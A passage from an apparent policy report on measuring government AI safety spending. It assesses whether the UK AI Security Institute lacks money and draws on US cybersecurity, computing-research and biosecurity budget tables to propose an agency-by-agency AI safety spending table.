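The claim that AISI lacks money looks weak after October. It would need about 100 more people to reach its reported target of 300 staff, and at £150,000 each they would cost £15 million a year, half or less of what the extra money provides. Its supercomputer share is probably enough for the kind of research it does. AISI may still fail to hire the people because other British agencies are looking for them too, and a larger budget would help only if AISI could also raise salaries. The extra money cannot buy access to Mythos 5.1 either.

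### Precedents for counting across agencies

Both accounts above rely heavily on guesses because no government publishes a table of its AI safety spending. Governments and researchers have built such tables for other subjects.

For some years, American budget documents have included a table of cybersecurity spending by agency. Cybersecurity posed a similar problem to AI safety, because almost every department spends money on protecting its computers and few have a budget line that covers all of it. The White House budget office asks agencies for their figures and publishes the totals, leaving out some secret work. The table is incomplete, but Congress can see whether a department's cybersecurity spending rose or fell.

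The report on federal computing research is closer to what AI safety would need. Congress has required it since 1991, and its fiscal 2026 edition divides the research of more than 20 agencies and departments into twelve subjects, including AI. Much work relevant to safety belongs to programmes with another main purpose, which would complicate any count of it, and the report already handles this problem for AI. Agencies report each programme in full under its main subject, then separately estimate what fraction of it contributes to AI, so readers can see both numbers without counting the same money twice.

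The report already lists the security and resilience of AI systems as one of the government's priorities for AI research. This includes making models easier to interpret and control, which is close to what safety institutes study. But the report's tables have no column for this priority. To add one, agencies would only have to split a figure they already collect.

A safety table modelled on the report would also share its weaknesses. The fiscal 2026 edition appeared in May 2026, a year after the budget request it describes. IARPA and the NSA are among the participating agencies, but neither has its own row, and the list of bodies behind the Pentagon's figure doesn't include the NSA. Definitions also vary. The NSF's own budget tables show its AI funding rising 3%, from $636 million in fiscal 2024 to $655 million requested for 2026. The government-wide report shows it falling 37% over the same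 period, from $825 million to $517 million. Without a written definition, a safety table would also let critics and ministers choose between conflicting official figures.

Other counts suggest how much effort this would take. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* has a section that gathers AI work from across the department's offices. The Congressional Research Service used budget office data to calculate that the president requested $181.4 billion for all federal research in fiscal 2026, about 92% of it for five agencies. AI safety work is probably concentrated too, so a first American table could cover most of it by asking NIST, the NSF, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, and perhaps the Department of Homeland Security.

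Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its predecessor have done the same for biosecurity without waiting for the government. They went through federal budgets for many years and published what each agency planned to spend. They separated programmes that serve only biodefence from those that also serve ordinary public health, such as disease surveillance. The second group accounts for most of the money. Separating programmes in this way would also help with the National Cyber Shield and Britain's biosecurity initiative, which account for most of the disagreement about the October package.

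A useful AI safety table would have to put a price on computer time and lent staff, which none of these does. It would also need a column for who pays, so that a grant that passes through three organisations appears only once. Some rows might look like this, with figures from the accounts above.

| Item | Who pays | Who uses it | Form | Yearly value | Portion that is AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
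| AISI's time on Isambard-AI | DSIT | AISI | Computer time | £3m–£10m | All |
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | OpenAI | Universities and non-profits | Cash | £2.8m over two years | All |
| AI Quantified | DARPA | Contractors | Cash | $6m–$25m | All |
| National Cyber Shield | Treasury | British networks | Cash | £20m over three years | Perhaps a tenth |

Departments would have to report actual as well as planned spending, since the exascale computer appeared in British plans for months without funding. They would also have to fill in the same columns for programmes that build AI. Otherwise a minister could count every borrowed engineer in the safety total and compare that total with a research budget that leaves out seven supercomputers.

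Secret work is the hardest part to count, but it doesn't have to stop the rest from being counted. The intelligence agencies could publish one combined yearly figure for spending on testing AI models, without naming programmes, as Britain does with its single total for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. If even that revealed too much, they could give the figure privately to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and the intelligence committees in Congress, which could then say publicly whether it was above or below the institute's own budget.
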